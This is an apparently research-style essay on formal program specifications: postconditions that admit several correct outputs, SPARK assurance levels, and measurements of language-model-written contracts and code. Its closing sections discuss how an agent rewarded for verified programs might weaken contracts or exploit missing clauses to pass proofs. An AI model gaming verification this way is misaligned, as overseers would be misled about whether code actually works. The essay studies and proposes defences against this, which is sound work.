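A postcondition that allows several outputs can accurately describe a task with several right answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain their benchmark with a search for the number 20 in the sorted array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], where it occurs at positions 1, 2 and 3. Their task asks for the leftmost position, so a postcondition that accepts any occurrence is too weak. The same postcondition is right for a caller who needs only some position where 20 is stored.

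### Tasks with several right answers

Such freedom is common even in programming contests, whose organizers define tasks carefully. In the problem about forming a rectangle from sticks, contestants may print the four lengths in any order and, if several rectangles tie for best, may choose any of them. For the sticks [1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4], the 1 × 2 and 2 × 4 rectangles tie. Each can be printed in six orders, so a correct postcondition admits 12 outputs. Of the 581 problems that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 489 have exactly one correct output for each input. They left the other 92, about 16%, out of their comparison with ordinary code generation because a test with one expected answer could reject a correct program.

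Sorting records by one key doesn't determine the order of tied records, as in the phone-book example. An author could require them to keep their original order, but that would exclude the usual versions of quicksort and wouldn't help a caller who doesn't care about that order. Shortest-path problems can also have many correct answers. On a street grid of ten blocks by ten, 184,756 routes of minimum length connect opposite corners. A postcondition that requires a valid route, with no shorter one possible, accepts any of them.

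An abstract specification may also leave a decision to whoever implements it. This method returns an identifier that is not in use:

```
method Fresh(used: set<nat>) returns (id: nat)
  ensures id !in used
```

One implementation could add 1 to the largest identifier in use, and another could reuse the smallest free one. A caller verified against the contract works with both, so a programmer can switch between them without repeating the caller's proof.

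The contract of `Fresh` admits infinitely many outputs for every input, but a program that ignores `used` can't satisfy it. The program `id := 0` fails as soon as 0 is in use. The sorting contract that requires order, equal length and the same set of values admits only two outputs for [2, 1, 2], yet one of them is wrong. The number of admitted outputs is therefore a poor measure of how serious a gap is. A contract is strong enough if every output it admits is acceptable. If the identifiers also served as secret access codes, the largest plus 1 would be too easy to guess, and the contract of `Fresh` would be too weak.

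### Proving only part of the requirement

Some authors knowingly accept a postcondition that admits wrong outputs, because they want to prove one property and check the rest by other means. AdaCore's adoption guidance for SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verification tools, gives such choices names:

| Level | What the tools establish |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset |
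| Bronze | Programs initialize variables before using them, and data flows as declared |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow or an index out of range |
| Gold | Selected properties that matter for safety or security |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness |

The guidance recommends silver as the default target for critical software and reserves platinum for the parts with the strictest requirements. Silver rules out buffer overflows on every permitted input, which tests can't do, and it doesn't require the team to write a full functional specification. A loop that overwrites an array with zeros instead of sorting it can also reach silver, so the proof isn't evidence that the program sorts, but anyone who knows what silver means will understand this.

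Lahiri describes a similar range for specifications in general. It runs from tests to assertions that the program checks as it runs, then to contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. It ends with specialized languages in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. For example, 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats this way. Lahiri wants teams to choose a point on this range based on how reliable the software must be, and to start where a request is most ambiguous.

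Lahiri's two-line postcondition for removing duplicates fits this approach because it specifies the intended reading of the request and leaves the rest open. He also reports evidence that incomplete postconditions find real faults. In a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring program properties had missed.

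### What a fuller contract costs

A clause that excludes wrong outputs also gives the verifier more to prove. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured this trade-off on 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model wrote a contract from an English request, then had to write a program that verified against it. Qian and colleagues also listed each problem's requirements by hand and checked automatically which ones followed from the model's contract.

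They compared a single draft of the contract with a procedure in which the model first lists the individual requirements and reviews its contract against them. They also tried both with a repair stage, in which the model may change the code but not the contract. These are the totals for four models, with 1,600 attempts per row:

| Method | Average share of requirements covered | Verified | Verified with every requirement covered |
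|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 71.6% | 1,136 | 703 |
| Requirements listed first | 77.6% | 1,049 | 730 |
| Single draft, then repair | 71.6% | 1,284 | 749 |
| Requirements listed first, then repair | 77.6% | 1,211 | 786 |

Listing the requirements first produced fewer verified programs but more that verified against a complete contract. A team that counted only verified programs would choose the less complete contracts. But for Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust problems, both counts fell, from 91 to 60 for verified programs and from 57 to 43 for those with a complete contract. Some of the lost proofs may be due to unnecessary or overly strict clauses, which don't lower the coverage figure.

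One of the lost proofs concerned a C function that adds the number at address b to the number at address a. The first contract covered both listed requirements and verified. The longer procedure produced these two clauses:

```
ensures *a == \old(*a) + \old(*b);
ensures *b == \old(*b);
```

The second clause is a useful frame condition because the first alone would let the function overwrite the number at b. But the precondition didn't require a and b to be different addresses. Suppose both point to the same variable, which holds 3. The function changes it to 6, as the first clause requires, but the second requires it to stay 3, so no program can satisfy both. Frama-C proved four of the five proof obligations and timed out on the new one.

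The author could repair the contract by adding `\separated(a, b)` to the precondition, which forbids such calls. Alternatively, the author could make the second clause apply only when the addresses differ, so that callers could still double a number in place. The failed proof shows that someone has to choose between these repairs, which was not apparent when the shorter contract verified.

Other proofs fail only because of the prover's limits. In a Python task that stores a value in a dictionary, the model added a clause stating that the length either stays the same or grows by one if the key is new. This is true of any such update, but Nagini, a verifier for Python, couldn't prove it. Deleting this clause makes the specification less precise but loses no correct behaviour, while deleting the clause about b in the C example would hide a real ambiguity. The verifier reports both as unproved,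 so the author has to work out which kind of failure each one is.

### Postconditions that reject correct programs

Adding detail can also make a contract wrong, as in Gemini 3.1 Pro's faulty postcondition for the problem about circles. The circles are all centred on one horizontal line, and the task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that they cover. The postcondition was in effect a second program that collected a horizontal interval of points for each row of each circle, sorted the intervals, merged those that overlapped and added up their lengths.

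Claude Opus 4.6's postcondition described the same count more simply. In each column, it counts only the points in the circle that reaches highest there, because every other circle covers a smaller range around the same centre line. For example, with a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1, the columns from −2 to 2 contain 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 points. The total is 13, which Gemini's postcondition rejected. Opus's postcondition passed every test for this problem. Both were meant to allow exactly one output, but Opus's was easier to get right.

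A contract can also be impossible to satisfy because its precondition is too weak. Another contest problem gives n rectangles, guarantees that some point belongs to at least n − 1 of them, and asks for any such point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left the guarantee out of the precondition. Their contracts therefore allowed three squares stacked with gaps between them, where no point belongs to two squares. No program can satisfy a correct postcondition for that input, so even a program that solves every valid case would fail verification.

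These faults tend to show up as failed proofs, but they can still waste a lot of effort if the author assumes the program is at fault.

### Is one admitted output the right test?

The search for 20 shows what can go wrong when Silva and colleagues' test, which calls a specification strong if it admits exactly one output for every permitted input, stands in for the author's intention. Here are three postconditions, judged against two different requests:

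| Postcondition accepts | Admitted positions | Verdict by counting outputs | If the request is "any position" | If the request is "the first position" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any occurrence | 1, 2, 3 | Weak | Right | Too weak |
| The first occurrence | 1 | Strong | Too strong | Right |
| The last occurrence | 3 | Strong | Too strong | Wrong |

Judging by the count would reject a postcondition that allows any position, even when the caller asked for any position. It would also accept a postcondition that requires the last position when the caller wants the first, so every verified program would return a wrong answer. The second error occurred in the Dafny-Synthesis collection, where one specification, mentioned earlier, required the wrong behaviour.

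Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim that a weak specification misses part of the intention only when the task has a unique right answer. It would be a mistake to equate strong specifications with good ones, for instance by training a model to write only contracts that admit one output. Such a model might learn to require a particular shortest path when the user would accept any of them, and the program would have to do extra work to find it.

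The count can also penalize a contract for leaving open parts of the state that nobody uses. DafnyCert treats the final contents of everything a method may modify as part of its output. If a sorting method uses a caller's array as scratch space, its contract would sensibly leave that array's final contents unspecified. The contract is then weak by the definition, even if it completely determines the sorted result.

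The method could allow such freedom by replacing equality with a looser comparison. For the shared elements of two arrays, the tool could require any two allowed results to contain the same elements. For shortest paths, it could require them to have the same length. The author would have to state which differences don't matter, and a mistake there could hide a gap in the contract. For example, if sorted lists were compared only by length, every contract that fixes the length would pass.

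Randomized programs create a harder problem, which Silva and colleagues leave out of scope. A method that shuffles a deck of cards should be able to return any order, so a postcondition that requires only a permutation of the deck accepts exactly the right outputs. A program that returns the deck unchanged satisfies it too, but the postcondition shouldn't exclude the original order, because a fair shuffle occasionally produces it. The missing requirement is about how often each order appears over many runs, which a postcondition about a single run can't express.

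### Who checks what the contract omits?

A partial specification is safe to rely on only if its readers know what it omits and something else checks the omitted part. Gerhart and Yelowitz asked authors for both in 1976. The CompCert case met only the second condition, through an assembler that rejected the oversized numbers the processor model allowed. IronFleet's developers met the first condition by adding a comment about duplicate requests, and left the second to the service.

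The other check can be a run-time test instead of a proof. A team could prove that a sorting routine produces ordered output, then test the permutation clause by counting how often each element occurs before and after each call. This would expose the loop that writes zeros the first time it ran on an ordinary array. Lahiri notes that such checks slow the program down and detect an error only when it occurs. For a sorting library, those drawbacks may still be acceptable if the checks save weeks of proof work.

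Both conditions are harder to meet when an agent writes the code and its training or selection rewards verified programs. A human programmer usually has reasons beyond the contract to do the whole task, but such an agent may not.

Qian and colleagues address part of this by freezing the contract before the model writes any code, so it can't weaken the contract to get an easier proof. Freezing doesn't add a clause that was missing from the start. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number verified against a complete contract rose only from 8 to 11. The other 49 programs may be correct, since coverage measures the contract and not the code, but their proofs don't establish it. Qian and colleagues did not train the models to pass verification, so their results don't show how often an agent rewarded for passing would exploit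 a missing clause.

Listing what a contract leaves out also helps less if nobody reads the list. Lahiri warns that developers increasingly accept generated code with little or no review, even though only the user can say whether a specification is right. If the agent writes the list, the list may also be incomplete. It is safer if the requester decides which properties the proof should cover and tests the rest in ways the agent can't see or change.

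A weak postcondition is fine when the author intends the freedom it leaves. If every shortest path is acceptable, it doesn't matter whether a careful programmer or an agent looking for the easiest proof chose the one returned. Partial guarantees such as the silver level are different, because a procedure that does nothing also has no run-time errors. So a silver proof of an agent's code needs to be combined with hidden tests of what the program does.
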